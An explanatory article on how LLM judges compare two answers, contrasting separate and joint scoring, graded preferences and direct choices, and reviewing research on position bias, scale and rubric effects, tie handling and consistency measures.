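# Scores, graded preferences and direct choices: three ways to compare two model answers

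## What is the judge asked in each of the three forms?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. People compare two LLM answers to choose a model for a job, see if a change has helped, or collect preferences for further training. The judge may be a person or another LLM, and can be asked to compare the answers in three ways. In the score-based form, the judge gives each answer a number, and the higher number wins. In a graded preference, the judge says which answer is better and by how much. In a direct choice, the judge says only which is better.

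A program can check a multiple-choice letter or the value of a function at x = 2, but a travel blog post about Hawaii needs a judge. That request is one of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, but two good answers to an open-ended question may have few words in common. Multiple-choice tests can also miss differences that show up in a judge's marks. When the team trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, further on about 3,000 conversations, its score on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while the average mark that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its MT-Bench answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues attribute this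 to a style that GPT-4 marks highly, so the higher mark partly reflects the choice of judge.

GPT-4 did the marking there because human judges are slow and expensive. An LLM in that role is an LLM judge, and the usual name for the practice is "LLM-as-a-judge". Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it as using LLMs to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against rules, criteria or preferences set beforehand. They also write it as a formula:

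E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to evaluate, C is the context around it (usually a prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, P_LLM is the model's probability function for generating text, and E is the verdict. The model generates the verdict as it does any other text, so anything in the prompt can affect it, including the wording of the scale and the order of the answers.

An LLM judge therefore needs checking, and researchers mostly do this by comparing its choices with people's. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labellers, most of them graduate students. On the first turn of the conversations, where both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 85% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. This is a reasonable test of whether a machine can stand in for a person, but a poor test of whether the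 machine is right, since the people themselves disagreed about one time in five even with ties excluded.

Comparing two answers is riskier when the question has a known correct answer. In one case from the same study, a man buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45, which comes to $280. GPT-4 got this right when it solved the problem on its own. When it had to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it added 100, 90 and 90, wrote down 295, and declared the second answer correct. Over ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand. Current models would be very unlikely to get the bookshop sum wrong, but the case still shows how the answers being compared can mislead a judge that could solve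 the problem alone.

The easiest check is to run the identical prompt again and see whether the verdict changes. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the share of repeats that give the most common verdict. The check needs no human labels or answer key, but a judge that always picks the first answer would get a perfect score.

### One question and two answers

Suppose someone asks why we always see the same side of the Moon. Answer A reads, "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, about 27 days, so the same side keeps facing us." Answer B reads, "This is a completely understood phenomenon called tidal locking. The Moon once spun faster, but the Earth's gravity slowed it down until its spin matched its orbit. It now takes exactly 29.5 days to turn once and 29.5 days to go round the Earth, which is why the same side always faces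 us. There is no doubt about this."

Answer A is correct. Answer B makes one small error, giving the Moon's orbital period as 29.5 days, which is the time from one full moon to the next. The orbit takes about 27.3 days. B also explains how the Moon came to spin at this rate, which A does not, so a judge told to reward depth could fairly prefer B. If the stated criterion is factual accuracy, A should win, and B's confident tone becomes a distractor feature, meaning a property that is irrelevant to the criterion but may still sway the judge.

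If the criterion is accuracy, the instructions might read as follows. The replies are invented, and all express the same opinion so that differences in what they record are easy to see.

| Form | Instruction to the judge | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | "How accurate is this answer, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best)?" The judge gets one prompt with A and another with B. | "9" for A, "7" for B |
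| Joint scoring | "Here are two answers. Score the accuracy of each from 1 to 10." | "A: 9, B: 7" |
| Graded preference | "Which answer is more accurate? Choose: A by a lot, A by a little, no difference, B by a little, B by a lot." | "A by a little" |
| Direct choice without a tie | "Which answer is more accurate, A or B?" | "A" |
| Direct choice with a tie | "Which answer is more accurate, A or B, or are they equal?" | "A" |

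Separate scoring and joint scoring are both versions of the score-based form. In separate scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time, and the person running the comparison compares the scores afterwards. The 9 for answer A can also be compared with a pass mark, or with the score of a third answer added later. But the judge never compares the answers directly, so if both had scored 8, they would tie without the judge having called them equal. It is also unclear how much better an answer has to be to earn two more points.

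Published prompts for separate scoring have changed little in three years. In Zheng and colleagues' prompt, the judge gives a short explanation and then a single rating from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. In the template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge also reasons first, then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which adapts evaluation methods to Romanian, uses a scale of 0 to 10. The instruction often comes with a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge marks a single student's solution against a rubric and a reference answer. A numerical score is hard to avoid there, because the judge has to decide on partial credit and has no second solution to compare.

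Joint scoring puts both answers in one prompt and gets both scores in one reply. In the version that Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) use in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the judge compares the answers, explains itself briefly, and then rates A and then B, each from 1 to 9. An LLM generates text from left to right, so it has already written A's rating when it generates B's. The 7 in the example is therefore B's rating given that A got 9. The reply records a level for each answer and the gap between them, but not the score that either would have received alone, so it is risky to reuse B's 7 when comparing B with another answer. *DnA-Eval* (2024) uses joint scoring, aspect by aspect, to combine the sensitivity of a comparison with the readability of scores, although this makes the two scores dependent on each other.

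In a graded preference, the judge says which answer is better and roughly by how much, but not how good either one is. A pair of excellent accounts of the Moon would be rated a near tie, and so would a pair of hopeless ones. Wang and colleagues offer five options: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, B significantly better. They assign these the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which treats the step from "slightly" to "significantly" as equal to the step from a tie to "slightly". *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the judge replies with a number. A low number means a strong preference for the first answer, a middle one a near tie, and a high one a preference for the second. These numbers are easy to misread because a 1, the worst mark on a scoring scale, is here the best result the first answer can get.

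A direct choice records only which answer the judge prefers. The prompt in Zheng and colleagues allows A, B or a tie. A stricter prompt for news summaries, which Gu and colleagues reproduce, accepts only "Summary 0" or "Summary 1" and tells the judge that it need not give a reason. The judge must then name a winner even between two identical texts, and readers of the result can't tell a guess from a firm preference. A tie option helps, though "tie" can mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. Some researchers split it into "both good" and "both bad", which restores a little of the information about quality level that scores provide.

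A more detailed reply can always be reduced to a less detailed one. Scores of 9 and 7 become "A by a little", which becomes "A", but neither step can be reversed. The reduced reply may differ from the one the judge would have given to the simpler question. In the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 and still not prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

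When two answers share a prompt, one has to come first, and the judge may favour an answer because of its position. This tendency is called position bias. Scoring the answers separately avoids position bias between them, since the judge never sees them together. An order swap means asking for the same comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order. A tie is a result in which neither answer wins. This happens when the judge declares a tie, when the scores are equal, or when the two orders of a swap produce different winners and the researcher counts the result as a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons that an answer or a model wins, often with a tie counted as half a win.

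### The names

Both ideas are older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to derive measurements from paired comparisons, and in 1932 Rensis Likert published his method for measuring attitudes. The vocabulary for LLM judges mostly dates from 2023 or later, and it is confusing because it mixes two distinctions. "Pointwise" and "pairwise" describe how many answers the judge sees at once, while "score-based" and "relation-based" describe what the judge returns.

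| Form | Answers in view | What comes back | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | One | A number | Pointwise scoring, single answer grading, direct assessment, direct scoring |
| Joint scoring | Two | Two numbers | Pairwise scoring, score-based comparison |
| Graded preference | Two | Direction and strength | Likert-based comparison |
| Direct choice | Two | Direction | Relation-based comparison, pairwise ranking, comparative ranking |

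Joint scoring is hard to classify because it is both pairwise and score-based. *Split and Merge* treats it as a form of pairwise comparison. Li and colleagues first separated out the judging of one answer at a time, which they called "single-wise comparison". The conference version, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), renamed this "standalone comparison". They then divided pairwise comparison into score-based, likert-based and relation-based forms, so "score-based" originally referred to a way of comparing two answers side by side. The relation-based form was meant to avoid scores that might be arbitrary.

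The term soon changed meaning. Shi and colleagues cite *Split and Merge* when they introduce the terms, but they sort all LLM judging into score-based and relation-based, with no separate category for graded preferences. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) build on Shi's two categories in *EvalAssist*, a tool for refining evaluation criteria. They equate "score-based" with assessing a single answer and "relation-based" with pairwise comparison. This merges the kind of judgment with the number of answers being judged, and leaves no category for scoring two answers together.

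If an experiment finds that direct choices match human opinion better than separate scores do, the improvement could come from seeing both answers together or from not having to produce a number. Many experiments change both at once, so their results don't show which change was responsible. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* compares "direct scoring" with "comparative ranking", and *RealMath-Eval* describes the field as commonly divided between "pairwise ranking" and "pointwise scoring". The scheme in Wang and colleagues is more useful here because it tests pointwise scoring, pairwise scoring and pairwise ranking as three settings. Pairwise (joint) scoring serves as a control because it differs from separate scoring in what the judge sees, and from a direct choice in what the judge returns.

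In the strict sense, a Likert scale is a set of statements about an attitude. Respondents mark how far they agree with each, and the researcher adds up the marks. A single question with five ordered options is at most one item of such a scale, but writers on LLM judges use "Likert" for almost any ordered set of options. In *Split and Merge* it means a graded preference between two answers. Gu and colleagues reprint a prompt headed "Likert Scale Scoring" that has the judge rate one summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, which is separate scoring. Wang and colleagues call a plain choice between two answers "Likert-2". A reported result for "Likert" judgments could therefore concern any of the three forms, and only the prompt shows which.

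## How does scoring each answer work, and how much does the score depend on the scale?

Before a judge can score anything, someone has to choose the numbers and decide what they mean. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a typical prompt for separate scoring. It contains the question, the answer, sometimes a reference answer worth full marks, and a rubric with one line for each score from 1 to 5. For the accuracy of the two Moon answers, the rubric might look like this:

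| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement is correct. |
| 4 | One small error, which leaves the explanation intact. |
| 3 | Several small errors, or one that weakens the explanation. |
| 2 | The explanation is mostly wrong. |
| 1 | Nothing in the answer is correct. |

Answer A should get 5 and answer B, with its one small error, should get 4. Without the descriptions, the judge would have to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong number.

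The designer also chooses the step between scores. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), GPT-4o scores two answers jointly from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25, which allows 37 scores. The prompt forbids equal scores, so the judge must pick a winner, as in a direct choice with no tie option.

Some of a judge's replies contain no usable score. When Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, asked the open model Vicuna-13B for a pair of scores, it failed to give one on 77% of questions. They solved this by training models specifically for judging. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives the lowest score whenever the software can't find a number in the reply. This keeps every answer in the results, but it marks an answer down for the judge's mistake.

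The last step is to subtract one score from the other and decide what counts as a tie. Zhu and colleagues count only a difference of zero, but a researcher who distrusts small gaps could also count any difference under half a point. Whole-number scores often tie. Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be preferred. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave tied scores to 17% of the pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to 35%. On a scale from 1 to 99, Llama's ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly to 20%, perhaps because it gave the same few scores repeatedly.

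### Two ways to read the score

An LLM generates text in short pieces called tokens. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. When the score is due, it might give "8" a probability of 0.5 and "7" a probability of 0.25. The simplest reading takes the most likely number and ignores the rest. The other reading averages all the allowed numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

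average score = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k)

Here k runs over the numbers on the scale, and p(k) is the probability of k. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities corrects for any probability that went to other tokens. In G-Eval, a scoring method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the model first writes its own evaluation steps, and the score is then this average on a scale from 1 to 5.

Suppose a judge scores the two Moon answers separately from 1 to 10, with these probabilities:

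| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Answer B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.4 |

The average for A is 7 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.70 + 9 × 0.10 = 7.9. The average for B is 6 × 0.20 + 7 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.50 + 9 × 0.05 = 7.4. The most likely score is 8 for both answers, but A's average is half a point higher because the judge gave much more probability to a low score for B.

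On the pairs that tied under the first reading, Wang and colleagues found that the average favoured the right answer 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. But averages almost never tie exactly, so an answer averaging 7.41 would beat one averaging 7.40 unless the researcher sets a minimum gap. The average also treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, although the judge may not use the scale that way.

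Averaging helps less when the judge writes an explanation before scoring. In the same RewardBench test, the typical spread (standard deviation) of GPT-4o's probabilities was about 10% of the scale's length without an explanation and 4% with one. Once the judge has written, for example, "this answer contains one small error", the score is nearly settled. The judge might write a different explanation on another run, but the probabilities of the final number don't reflect that.

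When a provider doesn't release token probabilities, the alternative is to ask the model for a score many times and average the results. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that G-Eval did this with GPT-4, using 20 samples at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities.

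The division in the formula can also hide a serious failure. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, the small open model Qwen3-4B gave a probability of almost 1 to "A", which answers the multiple-choice question itself. The five allowed numbers had a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², but dividing by that total still produced a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts read this way were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from the ones it got wrong. They improved when the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

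These were forecasts, but an average score uses the same arithmetic. The remedy is to check the sum before dividing by it. Guo and colleagues treat a sum below one half as a warning. They also warn about options that begin with the same token. If a model splits 10 into "1" and "0", the first token can't distinguish the best score on a 1–10 scale from the worst.

### Changing the rubric's layout

Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after a problem with a judge for a financial advice assistant. They had added one example of an answer worth 4 to the prompt, and the scores of unrelated answers moved. To measure such effects, they had five LLM judges score 5,421 answers from four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5, at temperature 0. They then changed the prompt, left the answers alone, and counted how many scores changed. These are the results for their steadiest judge and one of the least steady,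 with ranges across the datasets:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| List the levels from 5 down to 1 | 20–24% | 32–46% |
| List the levels in random order | 19–28% | 34–37% |
| Label the levels E to A | 18–20% | 28–37% |
| Label the levels i to v | 16–23% | 31–40% |
| Add a reference answer worth 5 | 46% | 36–41% |

Most of these changes were small. On the largest dataset, reversing the levels changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores, by an average of about 1.2 points. But a one-point change can decide a comparison between two answers that both deserve a 4 or a 5.

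A change in scores can also be an improvement. On that dataset, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 raised the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores from 0.567 to 0.584. The 46% in the last row is the least worrying figure in the table, because a reference answer gives the judge new information. Adding a reference answer worth full marks produced some of the study's most accurate scores, but references with lower marks were riskier. When the prompt included an answer labelled 3, for instance, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give 3 to the answer they were scoring.

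Scoring each answer separately avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the scores in the rubric can still bias the judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, suggest that a judge with a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and may favour an option because of its place in the list. They gave six open models each rubric in ten orders, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every position. An unbiased judge would pick each of the five positions 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the first position 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost even.

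The order of the criteria also affects scores. When one prompt asked for scores on several qualities, such as coherence and fluency, moving a quality up or down the list shifted its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a 5-point scale. Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each prompt, first using scores from the usual order of levels and then using scores averaged over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of those changes may only be broken ties, since whole-number scores often tie and averages rarely do.

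Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Including two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over several random orders reduced the bias most reliably, and for the judges that benefited, five orders gave about 85% of the improvement that ten did. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement from ten random orders, because at temperature 0 the judge mostly gives the same biased score each time.

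### Changing the numbers

A 5-point scale can run from 0 to 4 or from 3 to 7. If a judge added 3 to every score, the differences between answers and the winners would stay the same. Fujinuma tested whether small open judges behave this way when scoring the coherence of news summaries. The figures below are rank correlations with human scores, where 1 means that the judge and people ranked the summaries in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

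| Scale | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1–5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 2–6 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3–7 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The numbering affects which summaries score higher, and no numbering is best for both judges. This is partly because models overuse particular numbers. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models gave far too many 4s, and the smaller Qwen models gave too many 2s.

Fujinuma's remedy relies on related models favouring the same scores. A smaller model from the same family as the main judge also scores the answer, and subtracting a weighted version of its log-probabilities from the main judge's removes some of the shared bias. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation across the four scales from 0.39 to 0.44. None of the judges had more than 14 billion parameters, so the effect may well be weaker in today's leading models.

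In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The human and LLM averages agreed best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. Agreement on 0–100 fell in between, so shorter scales aren't always better, and the best scale also varied with the task. On a larger set of items, individual LLMs were highly consistent from one scale to another for tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as spotting toxic text, but much less consistent for open-ended chat answers and summaries.

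This study measured whether people and LLMs gave the same score. Choosing between two answers doesn't require that much agreement, because a judge that scores every answer one point too high still picks the right winner. The results are therefore more useful for setting a pass mark than for choosing a scale for comparisons.

Xu and colleagues tried rubrics with 2, 3, 5 and 9 levels. Five of their six judges favored certain positions in the list least when the rubric had 3 or 5 levels. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled from 5 levels to 9. Given this result and the one from Li, Zhao and colleagues, a short scale is a reasonable default, though it produces more ties.

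### Running the same prompt again

In the worked example above, the judge gave answer A an average score of 7.9 and answer B an average of 7.4. If the software instead drew one score for each answer at random, according to the judge's probabilities, A would win 45% of the time and the two would tie about 40% of the time. B would win about 15% of the time, reversing the result given by the averages.

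Haldar and Hockenmaier had each of three open models (Llama-3.1-70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B) judge the same material three times with the same prompt and settings. They measured each model's consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

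Only one of the three tasks used scores. In it, the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly stable on coherence and consistency, but all three models were unstable on fluency. The low alpha for fluency may partly reflect the summaries themselves. If nearly every summary is fluent, chance alone would produce high agreement, so a few changed scores are enough to lower alpha.

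The judges were also inconsistent across runs on the other two tasks, which didn't use numerical scores. When they had to say whether a summary was faithful to its article, yes or no, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama to 0.79 for Qwen. When they chose between two chatbot conversations, with a tie allowed, it ranged from only 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen, the most stable of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs just 61% of the time. These results are evidence against blaming the instability on scoring, but they don't prove that scores are steadier than choices, because the tasks differ in difficulty as well as form.

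Setting the temperature to 0 makes the verdict repeatable but not more accurate. On the yes-or-no task, Qwen's accuracy was 79.4% for an average single run, 79.2% at temperature 0, and 80.6% for the majority verdict of three runs. The other two models showed the same pattern. For scores, the equivalent of a majority vote is averaging several runs.

### Scoring both answers together

Joint scoring is open to position bias. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), GPT-4 compared answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the result on 37 of the 80 questions. When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, only 4 results changed, which suggests that order matters most when the answers are close in quality. ChatGPT was a much less consistent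 judge than GPT-4, and its verdict between Vicuna and itself changed on 66 of the 80 questions.

Zhu and colleagues trained their judges on pairs of scores from GPT-4. To try to remove the bias, they added copies of the pairs with the answers and scores in reverse order. In a small-scale test, this raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 73% to 79%. Their largest judge, which also had more training data and other improvements, reached 91%, compared with 86% for GPT-4. The small judge mostly favoured the first answer, while GPT-4 slightly favoured the second. Newer models also differ, at least when they choose directly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 72% of questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 59%.

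The usual remedy that doesn't require retraining is to have the judge score the answers in both orders and average each answer's scores. Suppose the judge gives A 9 and B 7 when A comes first, but gives both 8 when B comes first. The averages are 8.5 for A and 7.5 for B. A still wins, but the disagreement between the two orders suggests that the margin is unreliable.

### Rubrics and answer keys

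Most of the evidence so far suggesting that scores are fragile comes from tasks where the judge has to decide what makes an answer good. Examiners have long dealt with this by writing a marking scheme, or rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how well LLM judges grade with one, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. For most questions, the rubric contained an official answer and one or more criteria with defined levels.

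The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six configurations also wrote answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet and one containing the official answers, and every judge graded all eight sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades. The blank sheet always got zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. For the model-written answers, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. The rest came from individual judges scoring particular answers unusually high or low. When a judge graded the same answer again, it gave exactly the same score 73% of the time, and more expensive models did no better.

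Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to agreement between judges, which went from 0.880 to 0.888 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by 7% of full marks. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the answer key, although the paper's title credits the rubric. This fits the finding by Li, Dou and colleagues that a full-mark reference answer improves accuracy. For the Moon question, a key that gives the orbit as 27.3 days would probably help a judge catch answer B's mistake more than a careful description of every level would.

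These results are less reassuring for close comparisons. The 95.6% is high partly because the answers differed so much in quality, and judges easily agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one. Lin notes that the test included few comparisons between two good answers. On six questions with no published rubric, most of them essays, the judges disagreed about as much as on many other questions but gave all the answers nearly the same mark, so their disagreement was large compared with the differences between answers they were supposed to detect.

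Detailed rubrics did not help with essays either. Even with 26 defined levels, the six writers' average scores differed by no more than 4% of full marks. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell which were better. No human examiner marked the essays, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

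## How does a direct choice work, and what do answer order and ties do to it?

In Zheng and colleagues' prompt for direct choices, the judge writes a short comparison and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Software reads only that letter. A direct choice needs no scale, but whoever writes the prompt still has to choose which replies to allow.

When a judge must choose between two equally good or equally bad answers, something irrelevant, such as their order, may decide the result. A third option allows a tie, and a fourth splits ties into "both good" and "both bad", which helps someone deciding whether to use either answer. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, records ordinary ties and "both bad" votes separately. Zheng and colleagues merged these two categories when they trained Vicuna-13B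 as a judge on 20,000 of the votes, so the trained judge could not report that both answers were bad.

The number of ties also depends on the instructions. The people who judged MT-Bench answers were asked to use the tie button sparingly, so they may have picked a winner in some pairs that they would otherwise have called equal.

### What happens when the answers change places

A direct choice puts both answers in one prompt, so position bias is possible. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. Three LLM judges then compared each pair in both orders, with ties allowed.

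| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The judge's explanation doesn't reveal that answer order affected its choice. Comparing two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 preferred the first as more detailed, citing its advice on dress and language. When the order was swapped, it preferred the other answer as more detailed, citing its advice on forms of address and eye contact. Either explanation would probably convince a reader who saw only that one.

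All three judges in that test favoured the first position, but newer models often favour the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), answer order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons of news summaries. The model favoured the second position in 794 of them and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in 273 of 329 such cases, but mostly favoured the first in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. A correction that works for one task could therefore make verdicts worse on another.

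Allowing ties doesn't eliminate the effect of answer order either. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight LLM judges compared replies that contained advertising. When the two replies swap positions, a stable judge should change each A verdict to B, change each B to A, and keep its ties. On average, 31.4% of verdicts failed this test, and even the best judge failed on 24.4%. A change from a tie to a win counts as a failure here, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for forced choices.

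Telling the judge to ignore the order is easy but unreliable. Zheng and colleagues' prompt already included that instruction. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added a similar one for six judges, and for five of them the verdicts became less consistent on average. Including three sample judgments in the prompt helped more. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human labellers stayed about the same and each call cost four times as much. Asking for two scores instead of a choice was also unreliable, lowering GPT-4's consistency to 51% but raising GPT-3.5's to 55%.

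### Combining the two replies

As with joint scoring, the usual remedy for order effects is to run every comparison in both orders. An answer that wins both times is the winner. Otherwise, the evaluator has to decide how to interpret the disagreement.

Under the most common rule, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and anything else is a tie. The rule is cautious, since a win in one order and a declared tie in the other also count as a tie. It can also produce ties when the judge has only two options, because a judge that always picks the first of two equal answers will pick the other one when the order is swapped.

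Some researchers discard the disagreements instead, which can make a biased judge look good. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and Claude-v1 84%, but only among comparisons where both the judge and the person picked a winner. Those made up 1,944 of 3,066 comparisons for GPT-4 and only 1,475 of 3,062 for Claude-v1. When Zheng and colleagues kept all the comparisons and counted reversals as ties, agreement was 64% for GPT-4 and 53% for Claude-v1.

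Both rules use only the letters. If the provider releases token probabilities, the researcher can average them over the two orders before deciding. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities that answer A is better:

| | A shown first | A shown second | Win only if both agree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A wins | 0.80, A wins |
| Pair 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Tie | 0.65, A wins |
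| Pair 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Tie | 0.50, tie |

In pair 3, the judge's preference comes entirely from the positions of the answers. In pair 2, the judge still leans towards A once the effect of position cancels out, but the stricter rule loses that information.

Wang and colleagues compared judges' most likely verdicts with verdicts based on all the probabilities, showing the two answers in both orders each time. On RewardBench, using all the probabilities raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.9% to 74.2% when it wrote an explanation first, and from 58.9% to 68.6% when it didn't. A tie earned half a point in this test, the same as a random guess earns on average, so breaking ties at random would not have produced the gain. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

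A researcher can instead show each pair once, in a random order, which takes fewer judgments. Over thousands of comparisons, position then gives neither model a systematic advantage in win rate, but the verdict on any single pair may still depend on the order the judge saw. With many comparisons, a researcher can also estimate the effect of order within the statistical model that produces the ranking, as *DIAL* (2026) describes.

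### Three measures of position bias

For *Judging the Judges*, Shi and colleagues collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 LLM judges. The judges compared answers from about 40 models with a fixed opponent. On MT-Bench, the opponent was Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software-design tasks, it was a human. The study uses three measures:

- Repetition stability is the share of identical repeats that give the most common verdict.
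- Position consistency is the share of swapped pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer both times.
- Preference fairness shows which position the inconsistent verdicts favour. It runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first answer, to 1, when it always picks the second. A score of 0 means no overall lean.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 80 pairs, the first position both times in 15, and the second position both times in 5. Its position consistency is 80/100 = 0.80.

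For fairness, Shi and colleagues multiply the number of pairs favouring each position by that position's share of the inconsistent pairs, and then subtract:

raw score = 5 × (5/20) − 15 × (15/20) = 1.25 − 11.25 = −10

The fairness score rescales the raw score using the lowest and highest possible raw scores. If these are −100 and 100, a raw score of −10 becomes 2 × (−10 + 100)/200 − 1 = −0.10, which indicates a slight preference for the first position.

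If the judge favours the first position on p pairs and the second on r pairs, the raw score is (r² − p²)/(r + p), which simplifies to r − p. In the example, that is 5 − 15 = −10. Fairness means little on its own, because a judge that reversed itself on 50 pairs, 25 in each direction, would score a perfect 0.

These are the results for four of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
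|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Repetition stability for these judges ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, even at temperature 1, so chance variation between runs can't explain most of the reversals. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku contradicted itself on 77% of pairs, nearly always by choosing whichever answer came second, in both orders. GPT-4 very slightly favoured the second position on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench.

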